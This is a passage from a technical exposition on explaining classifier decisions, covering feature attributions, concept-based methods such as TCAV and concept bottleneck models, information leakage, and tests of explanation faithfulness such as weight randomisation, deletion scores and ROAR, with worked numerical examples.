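| Near, in-patient $(1,0)$ | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) |
| Near, out-patient $(1,1)$ | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0.5 (+0.25, −0.25) |
| Far, in-patient $(0,0)$ | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0.5 (−0.25, +0.25) |
| Far, out-patient $(0,1)$ | 1 (+0.25, +0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 (−0.25, −0.25) |
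| Mean absolute value | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

People commonly summarise a whole classifier by averaging the absolute attributions over many cases and showing one bar per feature. The bottom row shows these averages, which are the same for all three classifiers. They correctly show that distance and patient type matter equally, but not that the first classifier is always right and the second is always wrong. Running the classifiers on the four possible applicants tells all three apart, and any one applicant is enough to distinguish the correct rule from its inverse.

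The signed values for individual applicants carry more information than the chart. They distinguish the correct rule from its inverse on every row, but they don't always distinguish it from adding points. For the near in-patient, both rules give the same output and the same attributions, although one combines the features and the other adds them up. The difference appears only for other applicants, such as the far out-patient. Somebody with the explanations for all four applicants could work out each rule, because the attributions plus ½ equal the output and the four explanations therefore include the results of the four tests. With 64 features, nobody can go through all the cases, and neither the bar chart nor a handful of local explanations gives the rule.

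The other methods don't do better on the correct rule. Integrated gradients needs a smooth version of it, such as $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. For the near in-patient, distance gets all the credit if the baseline is $(0,0)$, and patient type gets all of it if the baseline is $(1,1)$. If LIME uses each of the four combinations of kept and flipped features once, $D^2$ is the number of flips, and the linear model has a constant term, then both features get the weight $(1-u)/(1+u)$ with $u = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. That is 0.96 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.46 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.12 for $\sigma = 2$. So the width of the neighbourhood determines whether the same classifier seems to depend strongly on the two features or hardly at all.

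Trained classifiers show the loss of direction too. *DECAF* (You, 2026) trained 30 image classifiers on tasks in which an object's colour affected the label and changing the wall behind it preserved, removed or reversed that effect. The DECAF method compares pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, reveals both gradually, and counts responses that agree with the final difference separately from those that oppose it. The opposing part correlated at 0.96 with how often the labels actually swapped, while the total size of the response correlated at −0.04. In a further test on 135 classifiers of tabular data, SHAP values correlated at −0.21 with actual reversals, compared with 0.99 for DECAF's opposing part. This is good evidence that the direction can be recovered from outputs alone, though only for factors that someone has chosen to vary.

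In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed 46 people with a background in data science local explanations of a house-price classifier, generated by LIME or SHAP. They hid the feature names because participants in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanation. Participants understood SHAP explanations significantly less well for houses near the boundary between two classes. They predicted the classifier's decisions better when they also saw explanations of misclassified cases and counterfactual cases.

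## Explaining decisions through human concepts

Concept-based methods score how much a concept that someone names, such as stripes, matters to a classifier's prediction of a class. Most need the list of concepts in advance, so they can miss a shortcut that nobody thought of.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which works on networks that are already trained:

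1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. In some cases 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity $f_l(x)$ of a hidden layer $l$ for each picture $x$.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets in that layer. The concept activation vector $v$ has length 1, stands at right angles to the boundary and points to the concept's side.
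4. For each image of class $k$, compute how fast the class score $h_k$ rises as the activity moves along $v$: $S(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.
6. Repeat all this with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. If it doesn't, discard the result.

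The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. Two striped pictures produce the activities $(3,7)$ and $(7,4)$, and two random ones produce $(0,3)$ and $(4,0)$. The boundary with the widest margin is $3a_1 + 4a_2 = 24.5$, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as $h = 6a_2 - a_1^2$. Its gradient is $(-2a_1, 6)$, so the sensitivity along $v$ is $S = 4.8 - 1.2a_1$. For four zebra photographs with $a_1 = 1, 2, 3$ and $5$, the sensitivities are 3.6, 2.4, 1.2 and −1.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

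The score doesn't measure how large the sensitivities are. A network that responded a thousand times more weakly along the same direction would also get 0.75. The t-test doesn't fix this, because it only checks that the score is stable. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, even an average score of 0.52 over 500 runs is significantly different from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They trained four networks on captions of varying reliability, and used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as an approximate measure of how much it relied on the picture. TCAV scores followed this measure closely. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are good evidence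 for TCAV under favourable conditions, since the examples for the caption concept were unusually clean because Kim and colleagues had shuffled all the other pixels.

### Concepts that a layer contains but the decision ignores

A concept is decodable from a layer if a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the layer's activity. The decision doesn't necessarily use a decodable concept. In the welfare benefit networks, a probe on the input layer could recover all 52 noise features perfectly, including those with no effect on the output. Step 4 of TCAV is meant to test whether the decision uses the concept, because the sensitivity is zero if the score doesn't change along the vector. But as *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out, a concept's TCAV score also includes the contribution of concepts correlated with it.

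In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they recoloured a bar. TCAV nevertheless gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

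A simple example shows how this can happen. One neuron is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, another is 1 for green and 0 for red, and the score for "vertical" equals the first neuron. The concept vector for green is the difference between the average activities for green and red bars, one of the variants described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). Since 90% of green bars but only 10% of red bars are vertical, the difference is $(0.8, 1)$, or $(0.62, 0.78)$ at length 1. The sensitivity is therefore 0.62 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1.0. A fitted separator could avoid the error here, because the colour neuron alone separates the sets perfectly. In a noisier layer, the separator would probably use orientation as well.

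*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a partial remedy, drawing every example from a single class. With only vertical bars, the difference becomes $(0, 1)$ and the sensitivity drops to zero. But this requires both red and green vertical bars, and the data won't contain both if the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the class.

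TCAV scores are also unstable. *ICON decomposition* notes that they can shift substantially with small changes to the concept's examples, and that adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores. Reports of a TCAV score should therefore include the examples and layer used.

### Changing the concept in the input

Recolouring the bars shows directly whether colour matters, and Goyal and colleagues turn this into a definition. The causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

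$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\bigr],$$

where $I$ is an image and $do(C=1)$ means that someone makes the concept present and leaves everything else as it was. This is a counterfactual edit, averaged over many images. For the bars, Goyal and colleagues could compute it exactly:

| Share of red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Estimate from generated images | TCAV score |
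|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

TCAV scores are a share of positive signs, while the other column measures a change in output, so the two are on different scales and needn't match. TCAV's score of 0.76 in the top row is a problem, though, because that concept has no effect on the output.

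Measuring the causal concept effect requires only the classifier's outputs, but it must be possible to change one concept without changing anything else. This is easy for a coloured bar but hard for a photograph of a male doctor, where the ideal edit would show a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input, and used it to produce pairs of images that differ only in that input. The values in the third column come from these pairs. But the generator learns from the same skewed data as the classifier, so it may add cars when the input specifies bicycles. A second version, which edits an existing image, estimated the effect in the 99% / 50% case at 0.04 instead of 0.39.

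The average effect of a concept can also be 0 even when the decision depends on it entirely. Suppose a classifier applies the benefit's distance condition perfectly, and the data has equal numbers of in-patients and out-patients. Moving an applicant close to the hospital changes the output by +1 if the spouse is an in-patient and by −1 if the spouse is an out-patient, so the causal concept effect of living nearby is 0. The classifier with the inverted rule also gets 0, while the one that merely adds points gets 0.5. Computing the effect separately for in-patients and out-patients reveals the dependence, but one has to suspect that distance and patient type interact.

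### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of looking for concepts in a finished network, developers can build them in. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network, $g$, predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second part, $f$, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes such as wing colour to identify 200 species of birds. They compared three ways of training:

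- Independent: train $g$ on the concept labels, and train $f$ on the true concepts.
- Sequential: train $g$ first, then train $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- Joint: train both at once to minimise the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error.

The three models lost little or no accuracy. On the X-rays, they all did at least as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 20% of photographs and the other two 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

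A bottleneck lets people correct a concept's value and see how the decision changes. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct its value and let $f$ recompute the grade. In a simulation, correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues call accurate probes necessary but not sufficient for explaining an ordinary network, because it is unclear how to change only the network's representation of one concept.

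Even with the right concepts in the bottleneck, $g$ may detect them from the wrong evidence. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds. The bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50%, still about twice their error on normal photographs. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so $g$ could recognise the species first, perhaps by its background, and infer the wing colour from that. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied explanation methods to the concept predictions and found that these predictions did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

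### Leakage

Concept scores are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a bottleneck for the welfare benefit has concepts for the first five conditions but none for distance. Then $g$ could output 0.99 for "is the patient's spouse" when the distance condition holds and 0.90 when it fails, and $f$ could refuse everyone below 0.95. An officer who reads the scores sees a correct "yes" for the marriage in both cases, but the decision depends on distance. If the officer sets the score to 1 to confirm the marriage, the applicant qualifies no matter how far away she lives.

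This is called leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found it even when $g$ never sees the labels during training. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with no fours or fives. The true concepts allow only 50% accuracy here, but $f$ reached 69%. The predicted probability of "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, so it carries some information about which digit it is.

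Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the label was whether at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A classifier given only the true values of those two conditions can reach an AUC of at most 0.875 (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half). The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have also carried information about the third condition.

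Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the information about the label $y$ in a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ beyond what the true concept $c_i$ contains:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\{\,I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y),\ 0\,\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. For example, suppose $y$ is "$c_1$ or $c_2$", where each is true half the time, independently. Then $H(y) = 0.81$ bits, and knowing the true $c_1$ reduces this by 0.31 bits, or 38%. If the score for $c_1$ reveals the label completely, the leakage is 100% − 38% = 62%.

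Ordinary accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that were both about 99% accurate on concepts and labels. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other ended 30 percentage points below a predictor trained on the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, now uses the score.

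However, a model can have a low leakage score even if its decisions don't use the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures and found the lowest score, 0.0017, for one that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, compared with 0.0523 for a plain bottleneck.

One remedy is to train $f$ on the true concepts and round the predicted concepts to yes or no. In the welfare example, 0.99 and 0.90 both become 1, so the distance is lost. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

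Preventing leakage can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a leaky model with 500 additional unlabelled activations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are normally incomplete, and that developers should train models so that correcting a concept still works despite it. For each species, the leaky and non-leaky models shared an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts shared only slightly more, 4.45.

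This is a good argument for a radiologist who wants accurate grades and the ability to correct them, but it is less convincing for someone checking whether the rationale is sound, because about 26 percentage points of accuracy come from information that nobody has named. That information could include a shortcut such as the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this worry is legitimate but considers it a general problem of deep networks.

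The largest recent model of this kind, Steerling-8B, also has an unnamed part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this language model from Guide Labs, which has 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 concepts. Its concept module adds up contributions just before the output layer, so the score of each possible next word divides exactly into parts for the known concepts and a remainder. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute, and in smaller versions the share of the prediction that went through concepts grew with compute. The exact sum shows how much each component contributed to a score, but researchers still need to check whether the component labelled with a concept responds to that concept, and only to it.

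### A shortcut that is not on the list

All these methods depend on someone choosing the right concepts, but they need different things and fail differently when the relevant one is missing:

| Method | What it needs | Result if the relevant concept is missing |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Examples of each concept; hidden-layer activity and gradients | It gets no score, and correlated concepts on the list may get its credit |
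| Causal concept effect | A way to change each concept alone; outputs | Nobody tests it |
| Concept bottleneck | Concept labels for the training data; control over training | Accuracy falls, or the information leaks into other concepts |

Some newer methods need less human labelling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes "label-free" bottlenecks, in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, replaces the human labels. The concepts are then only as reliable as CLIP. Sparse autoencoders extract recurring patterns from a network's activity without a predefined list of concepts, but people then have to work out what the patterns mean.

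Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested what happens to concept scores when a classifier relies on a shortcut that is missing from the list of concepts. Their method, also called Hide and Seek, uses an image-text model to find 50 pictures that show a concept, masks the region where it appears, and measures the change in the classifier's output. In their main comparison, it agreed with the reference attributions better than TCAV did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 against 0.32 for one network on CelebA (photographs of celebrities). But the reference attributions also came from masking, which favours their method, so they added a test with a planted shortcut.

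They put a coloured block, one colour per class, at a fixed position in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. To measure reliance on the block, they subtracted each classifier's accuracy on images with blocks at its training rate from its accuracy on clean images. The difference starts near zero and becomes more negative as reliance grows. They then averaged the absolute scores that each method gave to a fixed list of genuine concepts, 26 for CelebA and 103 for COCO-Stuff (photographs of objects and scenes), and correlated this average with the accuracy difference:

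| Method | COCO-Stuff | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TCAV | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| Surrogate bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.28 | −0.84 |
| Surrogate bottleneck, CLIP | −0.62 | 0.71 |
| Surrogate bottleneck, SigLIP | −0.63 | 0.66 |

(A surrogate bottleneck is a bottleneck model that learns to imitate the classifier, and its weights serve as concept scores. The three versions use different networks to recognise the concepts.)

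A positive correlation means that the scores of genuine concepts fall as the classifier relies more on the block. It doesn't mean that the method found the block, which wasn't on any list. Tokas and colleagues describe the calculation in two ways. One is the calculation above, with 11 rates, and the other uses 4 rates and clean accuracy instead of the difference. Their significance levels fit 11 rates. With 11 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Neither TCAV result does, so both are compatible with no relationship. The surrogates with CLIP and SigLIP have significant correlations, but with opposite signs on the two datasets.

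TCAV may do badly here partly because its standard score counts only the direction of a classifier's responses, not their size. If a classifier becomes ten times less sensitive to smiling but still responds in the same direction, the score doesn't change. Hide and Seek measures how much the output changes, and that amount shrinks when a classifier stops using the genuine concepts. This result is stronger evidence for Hide and Seek than the main comparison, because the accuracy difference doesn't depend on masking. However, it comes from the method's own developers and covers only one type of shortcut.

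Even so, computing the correlation requires 11 classifiers with known rates of the shortcut, and an auditor usually has one classifier and no such rates. If all the listed concepts score low, the classifier might be using a shortcut, or the list might omit a genuine reason. Comparing accuracy with and without the block would show which, but the auditor would already have to suspect the block to make that comparison.

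## Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Nobody can compare an explanation directly with what an opaque classifier uses, so users have to check its faithfulness indirectly. A careful user would start by randomising the classifier's weights and seeing whether the explanation changes, which takes little effort. They would then remove the top-ranked features and watch the output, retrain the classifier without those features, and try the explainer on a model that follows a known rule. An unfaithful explanation can pass any of these checks, and some of them can also reject a faithful one.

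### Randomise the weights

Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a bird outlines the bird. The map looks right, but an edge detector (an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness) would outline the bird too, without any classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that tells the two apart:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
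2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by the rank correlation of the pixels.

A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for a random network as for the trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop maps by Grad-CAM maps.

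Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

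*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that explanations of a bird classifier clearly passed a randomisation test. Randomising the final part of the classifier lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0.

The result can depend on how one compares the maps. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird remained visible in the map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a white digit on black shows up even if the gradients are pure noise. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and Kernel SHAP maps also kept their outlines on fully random networks, because the patches come from the image and not from the classifier. Users should therefore compare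 the signed values instead of judging the maps by eye.

Passing is easy, since an explainer that returns random numbers passes perfectly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity. One factor of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Independent noise has zero covariance, so the factor nearly vanishes and the maps count as very different. Ranking explainers by how much their maps change therefore rewards noisy maps, and gradient maps are noisy.

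A good explainer can also do badly on a test that randomises a model's layers and expects the explanation to change. Suppose only the top layers are randomised, and the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake. The lake has no effect on the output before or after, so a faithful map should give it zero both times. Some networks also have connections that let activity bypass a layer. In one such network, Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful explanation shouldn't change much either.

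The randomisation test gives good reason to discard an explainer whose signed values stay the same after complete randomisation, but it is a poor way to choose among explainers whose values change. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also recommends repeating the randomisation several times, in case two explanations are similar by chance.

### Remove the top-ranked features

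If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top ones should change the output quickly, and restoring them to an empty input should bring it back quickly. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the classifier predicts for a case $x$ with $M$ features, $x_{-k}$ the case without its $k$ top-ranked features, and $x_{+k}$ the case with only those. The deletion and insertion scores are averages over all $k$:

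$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{k=0}^{M} p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{k=0}^{M} p(\hat{y} \mid x_{+k}).$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Some explanations pick out a set $R$ of features, such as passages in a text, without ranking them. For these, researchers measure sufficiency (whether $R$ alone supports the prediction) and comprehensiveness (whether the prediction suffers without $R$). Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, use the definitions

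$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\ p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)\bigr), \qquad \text{Comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0,\ p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus R})\bigr),$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the case without $R$. They then rescale both scores using the sufficiency of an empty input, $\text{Suff}(\varnothing)$:

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}.$$

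Take two pneumonia classifiers that ignore the lungs. One outputs 0.9 if an X-ray shows the metal token or the printed label, and the other outputs 0.9 only if it shows both. Otherwise they output 0.1. For an X-ray with both marks, $\text{Suff}(\varnothing) = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the scores are:

| Classifier needs | Explanation cites | Output with only the cited marks | Output without them | NormSuff | NormComp |
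|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either mark | Token | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Either mark | Token and label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both marks | Token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both marks | Token and label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

An explanation that cites only the token scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. Which measure gives the 1 depends on how the classifier combines the marks, so it's risky to report only one of them. An explanation that cited the entire X-ray would score 1 on both, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar length.

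The deletion and insertion scores also favor the correct ranking. For the classifier that needs only one of the two marks, deleting the token, then the label, then the lungs gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. Deleting the lungs first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.7, which is worse because a lower deletion score is better. For insertion, where a higher score is better, the same two orders score 0.7 and 0.5.

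### Masked inputs look like nothing in the training data

The calculation above assumes that removing a mark only takes away information. In practice, the tester covers the mark with a black patch, and the classifier has never seen X-rays with black patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

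This is missingness bias. Its usual measure compares how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{c} q_c \log_2 \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs that get class $c$ and $p_c$ the share of clean ones. If a classifier labels half of the clean scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is $0.1 \log_2 0.2 + 0.9 \log_2 1.8 = 0.53$ bits. Some of such a shift could be legitimate, since a mask may cover the tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues still found the shift when they spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely.

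The bias affects explanations as well as their tests, because LIME and SHAP also run the classifier on inputs with missing features. If black patches push a classifier towards "healthy", then masking almost any patch lowers the score for "tumour", and almost every patch looks like evidence for a tumour. A deletion test with the same black patches would confirm the explanation, because both share the same error. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on masked inputs to hide its use of race or gender.

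Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias at the output, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. They apply a linear map $Wz + b$ to its raw scores $z$, fitted so that predictions for masked inputs match those for clean inputs as closely as possible. With two classes the map has only six parameters, and on several medical datasets it did as well as or better than remedies that need more computation. LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans also got better sufficiency scores. I would not put much weight on the sufficiency scores as evidence of faithfulness, because the correction is fitted to preserve predictions on masked inputs, and sufficiency measures nearly the same thing. The explanations also describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one in use.

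### Retrain after removal

Another remedy is to train new networks on masked inputs so that such inputs are familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, first measured how much of the drop in accuracy comes from unfamiliarity. An image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. So most of the original drop came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

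Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute the explainer's attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the changed images, five for each setting.
4. Compare the accuracy with that for randomly chosen pixels.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random choice. Two methods that combine maps for 15 noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes their variance. The comparison required training 1,350 networks to cover 18 explainers on three datasets at five levels of removal.

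ROAR has a serious weakness for anyone looking for shortcuts. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on the metal token, and a faithful explainer marks the token. Once the token is removed, the retrained network can learn from the lungs and stay accurate, so the explainer gets a bad score even though it was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of some information is gone.

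In the welfare benefit example, suppose a network applies all six conditions perfectly and an explainer correctly reports that it uses age. A network retrained without age could still score about 99.7% on type A data, which makes age look unimportant, but about 92% on type B data, which makes age look important. The original network follows the same rule in both cases. ROAR mainly measures how much information the features add to a dataset, rather than whether an explanation is faithful to a particular model.

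Even with retraining, the shape of the mask can also reveal what was removed. If an explainer marks a bird precisely, the grey hole is bird-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognise it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies have found problems with replacing removed pixels with a fixed value. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking explainers by ROAR alone and recommends also reporting how much the attributions vary between neighbouring pixels, because this variation affects the ROAR score.

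### Plant a rule

All three checks so far infer faithfulness from a side effect. If experimenters plant a decision rule in a model, they can compare the explanation directly with that rule. For example, they might colour one area of each image so that only the colour predicts the label, train a classifier, and measure how much of the attribution falls on the coloured area.

A classifier can be accurate without having learned the planted rule. Bench-Capon's networks were 99% accurate without learning the distance condition, so a faithful explainer that gave distance no weight would have failed a comparison with the benefit's written rules. An unfaithful explanation can also pass such a comparison. Goyal and colleagues' bar classifier learned to ignore colour, so anyone who assumed that it had learned the colour shortcut would have marked TCAV's maximum score for colour as correct.

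Experimenters therefore have to confirm that the model learned the planted rule by changing the planted feature and checking that the output changes as the rule requires. If an explainer needs only outputs, they can avoid this problem by using a short program that implements the rule in place of a trained model. Either way, the result applies only to rules like the planted one. An explainer that finds a coloured square may still fail on a rule that combines two features, such as the distance condition.

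### When an irrelevant feature deserves its weight

People can disagree about the correct explanation even when they know the rule perfectly. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label on their own but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether the pressure is unusual.

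Here is a small version. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a sick patient and $-1$ for a healthy one, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for an older patient and $-1$ for a younger one. All four combinations are equally common, so age says nothing about the disease. The blood pressure, measured from the average, is $x_1 = y + x_2$. The classifier computes

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

and is always right. For a linear model with independent fill-in, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its difference from the average, which is zero here:

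| Patient | Pressure $x_1$ | Age $x_2$ | Output | Attribution to pressure | Attribution to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, older | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sick, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

For the younger sick patient, all of the attribution goes to age. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same numbers. Conditional Shapley values assign ½ each to pressure and age for this patient, so they don't solve the problem either.

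Removal tests don't flag the weight on age. Replacing age with its average changes the output to $x_1$, which is zero for half of the patients, and accuracy falls to 75% with guessing for those patients. Retraining without age doesn't restore the accuracy, because a pressure of zero is equally common among the sick and the healthy.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that such attributions are unfit for many of their advertised uses. A doctor who reads that age is the reason for a diagnosis would draw a false conclusion about the disease. An auditor who finds a high attribution to gender might suspect discrimination, even though the model only uses gender to remove gender-related variation from another feature. And nobody can act on the result, because a real patient's blood pressure rises with age, and the two changes together leave the model's output unchanged.

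The other reading is that the attribution is right about the model. The formula contains age, and changing only the age in the patient's record changes the output, so an explanation that left age out would be unfaithful. I think this reading is correct about faithfulness, and that Haufe and colleagues are right that faithfulness isn't what a doctor usually wants to know. The classifier's rationale is also sound, since the task requires judging blood pressure relative to age. The classifier makes no mistakes, but an expert might still reject it because age is irrelevant to the disease.

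Attributions alone can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, but testing whether the feature predicts the label by itself often can. The metal token does, while age in this example doesn't. Some methods give suppressors no weight, but Haufe and colleagues report that these methods either don't apply to non-linear models or have done worse on non-linear data.

Suppressors also complicate one of the arguments for retraining. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. Without retraining, removing the other 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model, and they took this as a false alarm. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise. If $a$ lists how strongly each feature carries the signal and $d$ how strongly it carries the noise, the best weights are proportional to

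$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{|d|^2 + 0.01}\, d,$$

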